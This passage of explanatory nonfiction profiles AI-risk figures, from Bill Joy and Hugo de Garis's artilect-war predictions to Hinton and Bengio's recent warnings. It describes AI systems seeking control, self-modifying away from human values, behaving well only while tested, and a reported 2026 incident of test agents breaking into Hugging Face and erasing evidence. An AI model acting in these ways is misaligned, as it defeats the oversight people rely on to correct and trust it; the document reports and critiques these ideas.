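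They met in February 2009 at Asilomar, in California. They chose Asilomar because biologists had agreed there in 1975 on rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The biologists had paused some of their own experiments and then resumed them under safeguards, so their example is a closer precedent for restraint in research than the weapons treaty.

The AI researchers did not pause anything. One group discussed fears of losing control of machines, another discussed nearer-term disruptions such as threats to privacy and jobs, and a third discussed ethical and legal questions. In its interim report of August 2009, the panel expressed overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly design ever better machines, and about large-scale loss of control. It recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems,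 and suggested explaining to the public why researchers were relatively comfortable. The members were judging their own field and had some interest in a reassuring answer, but most had also spent decades watching AI fall short of predictions, which was a respectable reason for doubt in 2009.

The panel had only a weak connection to Joy. It attributed the more radical fears to lay people, science-fiction writers and futurists, and did not present its work as a reply to him. John Markoff, who had reported on Joy's essay in 2000, covered the panel for *The New York Times* in July 2009. He mentioned Joy among the scientists who found such a future plausible and unnerving, but did not suggest that Joy had prompted the study.

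### Joy after the essay

Joy stayed at Sun until September 2003, and he did not leave for reasons of conscience. He told Reiss that he tried to work on things that wouldn't happen unless he did them, and that Sun was not always the best place for this. He expected chips to get a hundred times faster over the next decade, and thought better algorithms might bring the gain to a thousand. With such machines he "ought to be able to do something radically better". In 2000, the same progress in hardware had made him think he might be helping to replace the human species. Reiss called the essay "a striking display of ambivalence from a premier technologist", and the interview also shows this ambivalence.

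Joy stood by everything he had written and thought very few of the criticisms were well considered. He said the interesting ones concerned what to do, and admitted he had left that out of the essay because solutions would have made it less striking. He had published some suggestions in *The Washington Post* soon after the essay, to little effect.

Joy had also written two book manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made unnecessary. The second was a set of prescriptions, which he held back because they didn't satisfy him. "You don't get two shots at something like this," he explained. His decision was honest, but it meant that he never published a full account of how relinquishment would work, although he had made the best-known case for it.

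Joy made his most precise proposal two years later, with Kurzweil. In October 2005 scientists published the complete genome of the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and the American government put it in a public database. Joy and Kurzweil condemned this in *The New York Times*. They argued that the genome was in effect the design of a weapon, and that making the virus from it would be easier than building an atomic bomb from a blueprint, because the virus needs no plutonium or enriched uranium. They called for an international agreement among scientists to limit such publication, and for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

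Joy had finally identified a specific piece of knowledge he would have withheld, the genome, and this was relinquishment as fine-grained as anything Kurzweil had asked for. The scientists had published it because other laboratories could use it to study what makes a pandemic strain deadly and to recognise the next one. They did not withdraw it, and could not have done so effectively once thousands of people had copied it.

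Joy's call for defences was a larger change. In 2000 he had dismissed shields against genetic engineering as too slow to build and as dangerous as the threat, but five years later he was calling for one. He soon had a chance to help pay for it. He had joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins as a partner in January 2005, and the following year the firm started a $200 million fund for companies working on pandemics and biological defence. He put most of his effort into clean energy, which was consistent with his earlier remark to Reiss that the market did not count catastrophes as a cost.

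Joy seems to have made no prominent statement about AI's dangers since 2023, when warnings like his became common. Lifeboat Foundation's *Laude × CSGE* announces a talk he was to give on computing from 1975 to 2025 and beyond, including the future of AI and "the challenges ahead". It identifies him as the author of the *Wired* essay and as an investor in, and unpaid adviser to, the company Nodra.AI.

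Joy's record fits his essay fairly well on biology. He named something that scientists should not publish, and he backed work on defences even though this meant dropping one of his own arguments. His record fits less well on intelligent machines. He had promised to stop his work if he came to believe it made the world worse, and nothing he has said suggests he ever did, so he has not broken his word. But the danger he took from Moravec, that ordinary competition would let robots displace people, depends on investors as much as on engineers, and Joy has never publicly explained what would make an AI company too dangerous for him to invest in.

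## Hugo de Garis: building artificial brains while predicting a war over them

Unlike Joy, who had never tried to build the machines he feared, Hugo de Garis spent about twenty years trying to build artificial brains. For nearly all of that time, he warned that their successors might exterminate humanity, or that billions of people would die in a war over whether to allow them. He had studied theoretical physics and worked in the computer industry before starting a doctorate in AI in Brussels at forty.

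### Evolving a network instead of designing it

De Garis worked on neural networks, in which simple units loosely modelled on brain cells pass signals to one another. A network's behaviour depends largely on the strengths of its connections, called weights. He didn't know which weights would produce the behaviour he wanted, so he searched for them with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection.

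In his 2001 manuscript, de Garis describes how this worked in his doctoral research. He connected 16 artificial neurons to each other and to themselves, which gave 16 × 16 = 256 weights. With 8 binary digits for each weight, a string of 2,048 ones and zeros described the whole network. The computer generated, say, 100 strings at random, used each network to move a pair of stick legs on the screen, and measured how far the legs walked. The best strings survived and had "children", copies with a few digits flipped or with sections swapped between two parents. After hundreds of rounds, the legs walked quite well.

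The measure of success, here the distance walked, is called fitness. De Garis reasoned that if he could evolve one behaviour, he could evolve many, each with its own small network, or module. Other modules could detect things or choose between behaviours. He thought that a large enough collection would count as an artificial brain, but his computer was slowing down with only a dozen modules.

In 1992 an engineer in Virginia told de Garis about chips that rewire themselves according to a string of digits. He realised he could evolve the string, and so run the whole process at hardware speed. The next year he joined ATR, a telecommunications research laboratory in Kyoto, and announced that he would build a brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Most people in the field were then working with tens or hundreds of neurons, and they laughed at him.

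His tool for this was the CAM-Brain Machine, which the engineer Michael Korkin and his company Genobyte built in Colorado. de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, explain how it was to make a module:

1. It starts with a block of 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 cells, which are tiny identical circuits. Some are neurons, and the rest are blank. Every cell holds a short instruction, such as to grow straight on, turn left or split.
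2. The neurons send out growth signals. Blank cells that receive one turn into fibres and pass it on as instructed, until branching fibres connect the neurons.
3. The machine feeds test signals into the block and compares the output with what the human user has asked for. The closer the match, the higher the fitness.
4. It does this for 30 to 100 blocks, keeps the best, mixes and mutates their instructions, and grows the next generation. A run lasts 200 to 600 generations.

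Before the machine was ready, the team evolved a timer in software as an early test. The module had to output zeros for 30 clock ticks, ones for the next 20 and zeros for the last 20. Each correct digit earned one point in the first stretch, three in the second and two in the third, for a maximum of 130. A perfect timer evolved in about 150 generations. Another module detected a line moving down a 12 × 12 grid. Over about 90 ticks, it fired 35 more times for the moving line than for random dots.

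The team had "no idea how the circuit does what it does". They considered this an acceptable trade-off because their method offered "superior engineering, but inferior science", and they expected that hardly anyone would care how one module among millions worked. This lack of understanding was also part of why De Garis feared artilects.

A full run for one module could require 829 billion cell updates, which took 69 minutes on a specialised computer from MIT. The new machine, at about 150 billion updates a second, would need five to six seconds. This is slower than the "about a second" that de Garis and his colleagues advertised, but 10,000 modules would still take less than a day, compared with well over a year on the MIT computer.

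Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who profiled de Garis in *Hugo de Garis* (about 2001), thought the main limitation was the fitness measure, because the user had to specify exactly which outputs should follow from which inputs. That is easy for a timer, but nobody can write down the correct output for every moment of a conversation. The machine could make modules very quickly, but people still had to work out how to connect them to make a mind.

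### From Kyoto to Xiamen

The brain was meant to control Robokoneko, a life-sized robot kitten with a camera, microphones and 23 motors. De Garis and colleagues admitted that they chose a kitten partly for "political and strategic reasons", because a cute robot would attract media attention, which might bring more funding. *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (Bashor, 1999) reported that de Garis's test of success was whether the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour. Bioprocess Online (1999) mentioned experts who doubted that ever-bigger networks would yield any fundamental insight into how brains represent the world.

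The kitten never reached the test. *Genobyte's brain thinks for itself* reports that Korkin could show a virtual one walking on his laptop, and *Guinness World Records* listed his machine as the world's most complex artificial brain. But *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (de Garis and Korkin, 2002) still described the kitten's brain as "to be built", and the project had collapsed by the time the article appeared.

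De Garis had left Kyoto for Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels that bought one of the four machines for $500,000. *The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) reposted his bitter account of his time there. Switching on the machine often cut the building's power. It worked after the laboratory moved, but Starlab had not paid for it in full, and the hardware's designer switched it off over the internet. De Garis had seen it running for about a month. Starlab went bankrupt in mid-2001, with $100,000 of his own money invested in it.

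At Utah State University he turned to quantum algorithms for neural networks, and in 2006 he moved to China, first to Wuhan and then to Xiamen. In a 2007 interview with Norm Nason, *Hugo de Garis*, he said that a $1,500 circuit board could now match the half-million-dollar machine. Xiamen University gave him about 20 people, four years and 10.5 million yuan to build "China's first artificial brain" from tens of thousands of modules.

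After six months, de Garis, Zhou and colleagues reported in *The China-Brain Project* that one module, trained on three pictures of a person and six of other people, could recognise that person in new photographs. Their shoe detector rejected faces about 95% of the time. These were modest results even for 2008, when ordinary digital cameras could already find faces. The brain was meant to control a small humanoid robot. De Garis had begun his career by evolving a walk, but the team decided to use the manufacturer's software for the robot's movements. He retired in 2010, a year before the project was due to end. In *Hugo de Garis on AI*, Danaylov (2012) describes him teaching graduate-level mathematics and physics for free on YouTube.

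### Why an artilect might not stay obedient

De Garis's warnings predate his machine. In May 1989 he wrote an essay for a philosophy journal, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), in which he compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom had thought hard about the consequences of splitting the uranium atom. He thought the atomic bomb at least had the advantage of being "totally stupid".

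De Garis accepted that people would build machines that were clearly intelligent and completely obedient. These did not worry him, and he refused to call them artilects. He used that word for machines that could redesign themselves by experimenting on their own structure and keeping the changes that worked.

The difficulty is deciding which changes work. A machine can evaluate a change to one part of itself by a standard it keeps in another part, but some structures must be at the top, and an artilect that changes those has no higher standard for deciding whether the change was an improvement. Survival is the test for living things, and de Garis suspected that artilects might have to use it too.

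He therefore expected chance to play a large part in how artilects changed. Their "moral circuits" might change until they no longer felt any sympathy for people. If materials were short, they might then decide to get rid of the species that consumed the most. People couldn't predict this, because working out the effects of a change to an artilect's brain would take a better brain than theirs. De Garis thought built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would not help, since the artilects might change the rules too.

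Wiener had feared that people would give a machine the wrong purpose, and de Garis added that even the right purpose might not last. The point is important, but his argument has a gap. A machine that cared about people would presumably judge a proposed change by its current values and reject any change that would make it stop caring, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that removed the love. De Garis imagined artilects altering themselves almost as blindly as his genetic algorithm altered timers, but a very intelligent machine would have good reason to be more careful.

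But his conclusion doesn't depend entirely on blind changes. A careful machine can still make mistakes, especially when it designs a successor cleverer than itself. Among many artilects, those most inclined to copy themselves might come to outnumber the rest. De Garis claimed only that people could never be sure of the artilects' attitudes, which is hard to dispute.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

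The 1990 essay already divided humanity into Cosmists, who want artilects to be free to evolve, and "Terras", who want people to remain dominant on Earth. It suggested that the Cosmists could avoid a conflict by moving to a distant planet and building their artilects there, although some Terras might worry that the artilects would come back.

By 2001 de Garis could no longer find a way out, and he wrote that he lay awake looking for one. He had also taken a side, writing in the manuscript, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." For about ten years before that, he had presented both cases evenly, until friends called him a hypocrite for expecting humanity to choose when he would not. An American literary agent had found an earlier draft "fantastical" and very hard to sell, but the book came out in 2005. In 2008 he summarised it in a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, the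 attempt to build machines with abilities as broad as a person's. The paper fully discussed a third group, the Cyborgs, whom the manuscript had mentioned only in passing.

de Garis began the Cosmist case in this paper with scale. People live for about 80 years in a universe billions of years old, with a trillion trillion stars, and artilects could explore it as people never will. For scientists who have given up traditional religion, building such beings could be a religion of their own, and humanity's destiny would be to serve as a stepping stone to something higher. He added that people are curious by nature, that the artificial-brain industry will be too large to stop, and that China and the United States will not let each other get ahead in robot soldiers. These last three are reasons to expect artilects rather than to want them. A Terran could accept them all and be more frightened as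 a result.

De Garis makes the case better with a story in the manuscript. An alien visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. There will be no plants, animals or Beethoven's Ninth. He expected readers to see this as a tragedy, even though the creatures that did evolve ate bacteria in enormous numbers, and to conclude that stopping the artilects would be one too. The story works partly because readers are among the creatures that benefited. Unlike bacteria, people have plans and wishes and can object to being replaced.

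The Terrans' main concern is risk. An artilect might think as little of killing a person as a person does of swatting a mosquito, and the only way to rule this out is never to build one. If artilects evolve rather than follow a design, nobody will be able to predict their behaviour. The Terrans also call the Cosmists selfish for gambling with the lives of people who never agreed to it. This seems the hardest objection for a Cosmist to answer, because the benefits de Garis describes go mainly to the artilects. But his Terrans are also prepared to kill millions of Cosmists, a certain harm, to remove a risk of unknown size.

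The Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their brains. Some of them argue that if everyone did this, there would be nothing to fight about. De Garis replied that this would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He calculated that a grain of matter the size of a sugar crystal could have trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain. A mother who added one to her newborn's brain would in effect kill the baby, because only about a trillionth of its thinking would still be human. Terrans would hate such an "artilect in human disguise" as much as any other artilect, and fear it more because they couldn't easily recognise it.

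Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, also expected machines to overtake people, but he preferred the Cyborg solution. In 2002 surgeons connected an array of 100 electrodes to a nerve in his arm. De Garis's reply is a weak objection to such implants, which leave nearly all of a person's thinking in the biological brain. Chris Malcolm, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, rejected the idea that robots would take over. Someone can accept that machines will become clever and still doubt that they will take over, since the cleverest people do not generally rule the world.

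### From disagreement to war

The 2008 paper sets out how the disagreement would lead to war:

1. Molecule-sized robots reveal how the brain works, and engineers copy what they learn.
2. Household robots improve every year, and artificial brains become the world's largest industry.
3. As the gap in intelligence closes, people become alarmed, and Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties form.
4. Extremists assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories.
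5. The Terrans see that they must act before artilects are too powerful to defeat. They seize the world government that de Garis expected by mid-century and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs.
6. The Cosmists have seen this coming and have armed themselves.

While at Xiamen, de Garis told Bruno Bayley in an interview for Motherboard that he rejected "the Terminator scenario" of humans against machines. He thought people would notice the danger early enough to fight each other first.

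The fifth step is the crucial one. A side that expects to be helpless later has a reason to attack now, which gives the other side a reason to prepare. This is a recognised cause of war, but war does not always follow. The United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to consider a first strike during the Cold War, and neither launched one.

De Garis never clearly explained who would do the fighting. He expected the rivalry between China and the United States to entrench Cosmism in their defence ministries, which suggests a war between countries rather than between philosophies. In 1990 he hoped that a world government might enforce a ban on artilects, but by 2008 he treated it as something for the Terrans to capture. Goertzel doubted that there would be another world war, and thought that if there was, it would be about religion, money and national pride.

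### A trillion trillion times the brain

De Garis based his claim that artilects would be godlike on a calculation. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion (10¹¹) neurons, each with 10,000 (10⁴) connections, and that each connection carries up to 10 signals a second. If each signal counts as one bit, the total is up to 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹⁶ bits a second.

He imagined the machine as an apple-sized object that stores one bit on each of its 10²⁴ atoms and can switch each atom in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). He put its speed at roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second, which gave a ratio of 10⁴⁰ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. His figures for the atoms and switching time give a speed of 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹, so the ratio should be 10²³. The error hardly matters, and a real apple has about 10²⁵ atoms.

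Heat is a more serious problem. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A machine that erased 10³⁹ bits a second would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, about 17 times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. De Garis knew that such a machine would explode, and he relied on reversible computing, which can in theory avoid this heat by never erasing information. Nobody has built a reversible computer remotely like the one he described. He also expected that by about 2020 it would be possible to store a bit on a single atom. IBM researchers did this in 2017, but only with one very cold atom under a special microscope, not with every atom in an object the size of an apple.

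Even if someone built the machine, its switching speed would not tell us how intelligent it was. The best evidence for this comes from de Garis himself, who wrote that the top supercomputers of 2008 were close to the brain's 10¹⁶ bits a second but "far from being intelligent by human standards". The figure measures how often the parts change, not how they are organised. Each atom in a warm stone vibrates some 10¹³ times a second, so a similar count would give the stone a far higher figure than a brain.

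There is also no reason to think that intelligence rises in proportion to speed. A factor of 10²⁴ is about 80 doublings, and each doubling of a computer's speed tends to add a modest amount to a chess program's playing strength rather than doubling it. De Garis did say that the artilect must first be "made intelligent" with the help of neuroscience, but in the manuscript he often wrote simply that artilects would be trillions of trillions of times smarter. His fears did not depend on this claim, because a machine that was merely much better than people at planning and persuasion could be dangerous.

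### Gigadeath

De Garis predicted "gigadeath", his word for the death of billions in a war. He based the prediction on a graph of deaths in three past wars (1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second) and extended the curve to the late twenty-first century.

The result is easy to check. The midpoints of the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War are about 133 years apart, and another 133 years brings us to 2075. If the death toll grows by the same factor again, it will reach the figures below. The last row uses a higher toll for the Napoleonic Wars, closer to many historians' estimates.

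| Napoleonic Wars | Second World War | Growth | War in 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 million | 50 times | 2.5 billion |
| 1 million | 100 million | 100 times | 10 billion |
| 5 million | 75 million | 15 times | 1.1 billion |

His graph therefore implies "billions" of deaths, but the estimate ranges from about a tenth of humanity to practically everyone. Extrapolating from only the two world wars would give some 65 billion deaths, several times the future world population. The result also depends on which other wars are included. The Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people in China in the mid-nineteenth century, would not fit the smooth curve, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War.

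A nuclear war could kill billions, so the number isn't absurd. But the evidence for it is the power of the weapons, not a line through three points. The graph also projects only how many people a major war might kill, not how likely an artilect war is.

### The votes

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe humanity out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did. He took this nearly even split as a sign that the conflict would be especially bitter.

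These votes are weak evidence about public opinion. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are probably more interested in them than most, and they voted just after hearing de Garis describe them. He gave no audience sizes or exact counts, and his question allowed only yes or no, so nobody could vote to wait or to build something less powerful. Voting yes also had no consequences for the voter. Unlike the later surveys of AI researchers, the votes did not come from a systematic sample of any group.

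The votes support his forecast of war even less. De Garis noticed that most people were, like him, "highly ambivalent". An audience can split evenly because nearly everyone in it is torn, without containing two hostile camps, and people who see merit in both sides are usually less likely to fight.

### "Part of the problem"

De Garis called himself "schizophrenic" about his work, meaning divided. He wrote that he was publicly a Terran, because he was raising the alarm, and privately a Cosmist. He explained that if he had been wholly Cosmist, he would have quietly got on with building brains. He would have been proud to die as the "father of the artificial brain", but the thought that history might call him the "father of gigadeath" horrified him. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he had lived for years with what that did to a family.

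De Garis told Goertzel that he felt "part of the problem", and that this gave him a strong moral obligation to start a public discussion. He did not think it obliged him to stop. Besides his religious awe and his belief that it was too early, he had a version of the replacement argument: "Even if I fail to build an artificial brain, others will succeed." He also expected to die before any artilect existed. When Nason asked him directly why he continued, he explained what "a strong Cosmist" would think and did not mention his own doubts.

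Goertzel's contrast between de Garis and Joy, who had warned only about technologies near his own work, fits what the two men intended better than what they accomplished. Sun's processors probably did more to bring intelligent machines closer than de Garis's four machines, which evolved timers and line detectors. The brain he planned for the kitten was not even an artilect by his own definition, because people would choose its parts and connect them.

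The alarm may also have been useful to him. In the 1980s he had made more than 150 appearances in the European media to campaign for what he called men's liberation, and he wrote that this had taught him he could promote a new ideology. He wanted publicity for the kitten because it might bring funding, and he hoped that his standing as a brain builder would make people listen to his warnings. But the warnings also damaged that standing, and talking only about the kitten would have been safer for his career. When he tried to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on the ethics of artilects, Singer replied that he couldn't decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

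### What the alarm changed

De Garis's fears don't seem to have changed his research. In his published accounts, he never describes giving up an experiment, withholding a design or limiting what a module could do for safety. The early modules could not learn from experience, but only because the team thought this would be too complicated, and they later hoped to add it. The work slowed or stopped when a laboratory closed, a bill went unpaid or he retired.

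De Garis's proposals in China are harder to reconcile with his warnings. He had predicted since 2001 that rivalry between China and the United States would help to make artilects unstoppable. *The China-Brain Project*, which he and colleagues wrote in October 2008, sets out his view that China should aim to dominate the artificial-brain industry. He wanted a national agency like NASA, with thousands of scientists and engineers, and expected other countries to copy it quickly. He was therefore recommending the kind of race he had named as a cause of the war. A Cosmist could defend this, but de Garis said he raised the alarm to give humanity more time to choose, and it is hard to see how his proposal did that.

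De Garis had some influence on other people's research, mainly through his methods. The idea of evolving circuits directly in hardware gained its own conferences and journals. Others also evolved networks of the kind he had used, and *Evolved neural networks based on cellular automata for sensory-motor controller* describes some that steered a simulated robot. Goertzel admired de Garis's courage in raising the issue but doubted that the war he predicted would happen. Undeterred by the warning, Goertzel then joined the project in Xiamen, where he helped to lead the work on language, and co-wrote de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011), in *The China Brain Project*.

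In 2012 de Garis was advising on a Hollywood film and believed that the question of whether machines should become the dominant species would be mainstream by 2014. It took about ten years longer, and the systems that made it mainstream owed little to his work. Their makers train them by calculating how each weight should change to reduce the error, rather than by breeding random variations, as he did. Like him, they have only a limited idea of how the resulting networks work.

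## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and why Yann LeCun disagrees

Three researchers did much to establish the training method that overtook de Garis's approach. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues showed how much a network could learn from this method, called backpropagation because it works backwards from the error in the output. Yann LeCun, who had spent a year with Hinton in Toronto, used it at Bell Labs to train networks that read handwritten cheques. Yoshua Bengio worked with LeCun there in the 1990s and later trained networks to predict the next word of a text, as today's language models do. All three kept working on neural networks through years when most of the field had given up on them. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which Atom Heart Magazine's *Hinton* mentions.

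Since 2023 Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI may wipe out humanity, and LeCun has told the public not to believe it. All three understand the same mathematics and have won many of the same honours, so it's hard to attribute the disagreement to ignorance on either side.

### "Too sweet"

Hinton was worried about AI long before 2023. In *The Doomsday Invention*, an article for *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) reports overhearing him tell the philosopher Nick Bostrom, at a meeting in London, that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. "I could give you the usual arguments," Hinton replied. "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too *sweet*."

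Khatchadourian recognised that Hinton was echoing Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet". Oppenheimer was explaining a decision that he and others had already made, whereas Hinton was still doing his work and had no plans to stop.

At the same meeting, Hinton said that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, though he allowed one exception, a baby and its mother. He was still using this example nine years later. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024) reported him comparing humanity's future position with that of a three-year-old. He therefore had his main argument about control by 2015, but did not think the problem was urgent. In Tom's Guide's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’s’ warnings about AI are getting serious attention*, he recalls thinking that machines smarter than people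 were "30 to 50 years or even longer away".

### Leaving Google

Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023, at 75. According to Fortune (2023), he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. Sara Brown, reporting for MIT's business school, writes that he also cited his age. He called Google a "proper steward" of the technology and was not resigning in protest against it.

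Hinton made his best-known remark about his life's work in an interview with *The New York Times*, quoted in an earlier report by Fortune (2023). He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that another researcher would have done the work in his place. Hinton seems to have had little faith in this replacement argument, since he called it an excuse. It may well be true in his case, because several groups were working on backpropagation in the 1980s. He also told the *Times* that he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, but the newspaper noted that he no longer did.

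Both *Fortune* and the *Times* described Hinton as regretting his work. But when Ben Lazarus of *The Spectator* asked him directly, he said, "I don't really have regrets." He explained that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain, so working on AI was "a wise decision at the time" even if it had turned out to be unfortunate. He told the BBC that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something now so dangerous. These remarks are consistent, because a person can be sad about how a decision turned out without thinking it was wrong.

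Hinton's 2023 remarks are harder to reconcile with what he told Bostrom in 2015. He already expected governments to abuse AI, and he counted its benefits among "the usual arguments" for the research, which he passed over to give his real reason. By 2023 he was citing those benefits to justify the work.

### What identical copies can do

In an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton says the public's view changed with ChatGPT, but that his own changed when he realised that digital intelligences have something that makes them "far superior" to biological ones. He meant the way they share what they learn. Engineers use it whenever they train a large model:

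1. They put identical copies of the network on many computers.
2. Each copy reads a different batch of text and calculates how its weights should change to predict that text better.
3. The computers exchange these calculations and average them.
4. Every copy makes the same averaged change, so they are identical again, and each has learned from text that only the others read.

If n copies of a model share the weights w, and g₁ to gₙ are the directions in which their errors increase, each copy replaces w with w − η(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, where η is a small number that sets the step size. A thousand copies can process a thousand times as much text as one copy in the same time.

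People can't do this. The strength of a connection in one brain is useless in another, because the second brain has different neurons and different wiring. A teacher can only produce sentences, and the student's brain has to adjust its own connections until it would produce similar ones. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, can pass on 16 trillion bits in a single exchange, which is as much as 160 billion sentences, or about 25,000 years of speech at one sentence every five seconds.

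The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because much of what the copies exchange is redundant and engineers can compress it several hundredfold with little loss. The difference is still enormous.

Hinton came to this view while trying to make AI use less electricity. He had been studying analogue hardware, which would save energy as the brain does, but each device would have its own quirks, so its weights would be useless in any other device. He had long assumed that making networks more like brains would make them better, but he now suspected that digital networks were already the better design, despite the power they consumed. He also saw evidence for this in chatbots, which had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain yet contained far more knowledge than any one person. He told Lazarus he was also impressed when Google's language model PaLM could explain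 why a joke was funny.

The argument explains well how machines could come to know more than people. It doesn't show that they would be dangerous, because a library also holds more than any reader knows without being dangerous. The copies also do most of their sharing in training, since a finished chatbot doesn't ordinarily change its weights as it talks to people.

Hinton's case that more knowledgeable AI systems could be dangerous depends on his argument about control. Engineers give AI systems goals, and more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek control even if nobody asked it to. LeCun rejects this part of Hinton's case, which is close to Wiener's argument about purposes. Hinton himself was not certain of it in 2023. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

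### Hinton in 2026

Hinton's warnings became more urgent after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to erase the evidence. On 16 September he privately briefed members of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited both parties, but SBS News' *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came.

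Asked how long Congress had to act, Hinton said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act Before AI Becomes* (2026) reports that he said this during the briefing, while SBS News reports that he said it afterwards. He told reporters that AI was now "designing better AI", which he called recursive self-improvement, and that it would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

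AI systems in 2026 help researchers design better AI systems. But 24 часа's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* reported that Hinton, speaking to Channel 4 News that autumn, described recursive self-improvement as a stage still ahead, in which systems would build their successors without human help. His deadline of a year makes sense only if this assistance is about to become full automation, and he did not explain how he had estimated that.

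The briefing had little immediate effect on the law. Kennedy said Congress should take even a 1% chance of disaster seriously but wasn't ready to attempt a global solution. He also asked the Senate to quickly pass a bill to keep AI agents under human control, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it.

The same month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. He complained that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton told *The Guardian* in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

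Huang has a point about the number. Hinton did not calculate it, and he has said that his own impression is above 50% but that he lowers it because colleagues he respects are less worried. The estimate therefore partly reflects his friends' opinions, including LeCun's. He has also made at least one bad forecast. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still hiring them. Huang's "all" seems too strong, though, because Hinton's longest-standing prediction was that neural networks would work, and their success made Nvidia one of the most valuable companies in the world.

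The bus comparison is a weaker reply than it sounds. A passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, but delaying AI would also delay the large benefits Hinton himself expects from it. Those benefits might justify some risk, just as a very sick person might accept a risky ride to hospital. The comparison works better as a complaint about consent, since most people exposed to AI's risks never chose to take them.

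Constantin reports that on the day the interview appeared, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. They asked for a global organisation that would decide how securely developers must contain AI models capable of hacking and track any escapes.

#### "Better off never developing it"

*The Guardian* published another interview with Hinton on 3 November 2026, before a screening of a documentary about AI in which he appears. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* presents the most widely repeated quotation as a firm judgement in its headline, but in the article Hinton's sentence begins with "it might be that", which makes it a doubt. He also denied being a doomer and thought AI could still lead to a wonderful future.

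He was also talking about harms other than extinction. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’* quotes him describing a failure with "a huge gap between rich and poor", massive unemployment and "society being torn apart". He added, "my gut is that we're still in control".

Hinton expected an accident on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2026 or in 2027. His examples, according to Atom Heart Magazine, were an attack that causes a large partial blackout and one that shuts down the financial system for a week. In September he had called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl", but by November he was comparing it to the much less harmful 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and saying that Chernobyl was still to come.

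He proposed a regulator like the one that approves drugs in the United States. Before releasing a model, companies would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. He said thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, showed why suing companies afterwards isn't enough. The proposal is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. It is less reassuring about the danger Hinton fears most, because a clever machine, unlike a drug, might recognise that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over.

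Hinton's position on slowing down has changed more than his position on risk. In 2023 he told Lazarus there was no chance "whatsoever" of a pause, because China would not join one. In 2026 he wanted governments to slow the race, and 24 часа reports that he rejected the argument that the West must press on to stay ahead of China. He has pointed out that no government wants to lose control to its own machines, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing nuclear war. These are reasons to try for an agreement, though China's willingness to slow down is as uncertain as it was in 2023.

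### Bengio on not looking

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months. That August he published an essay on his website, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, about why people like him had taken so long to worry.

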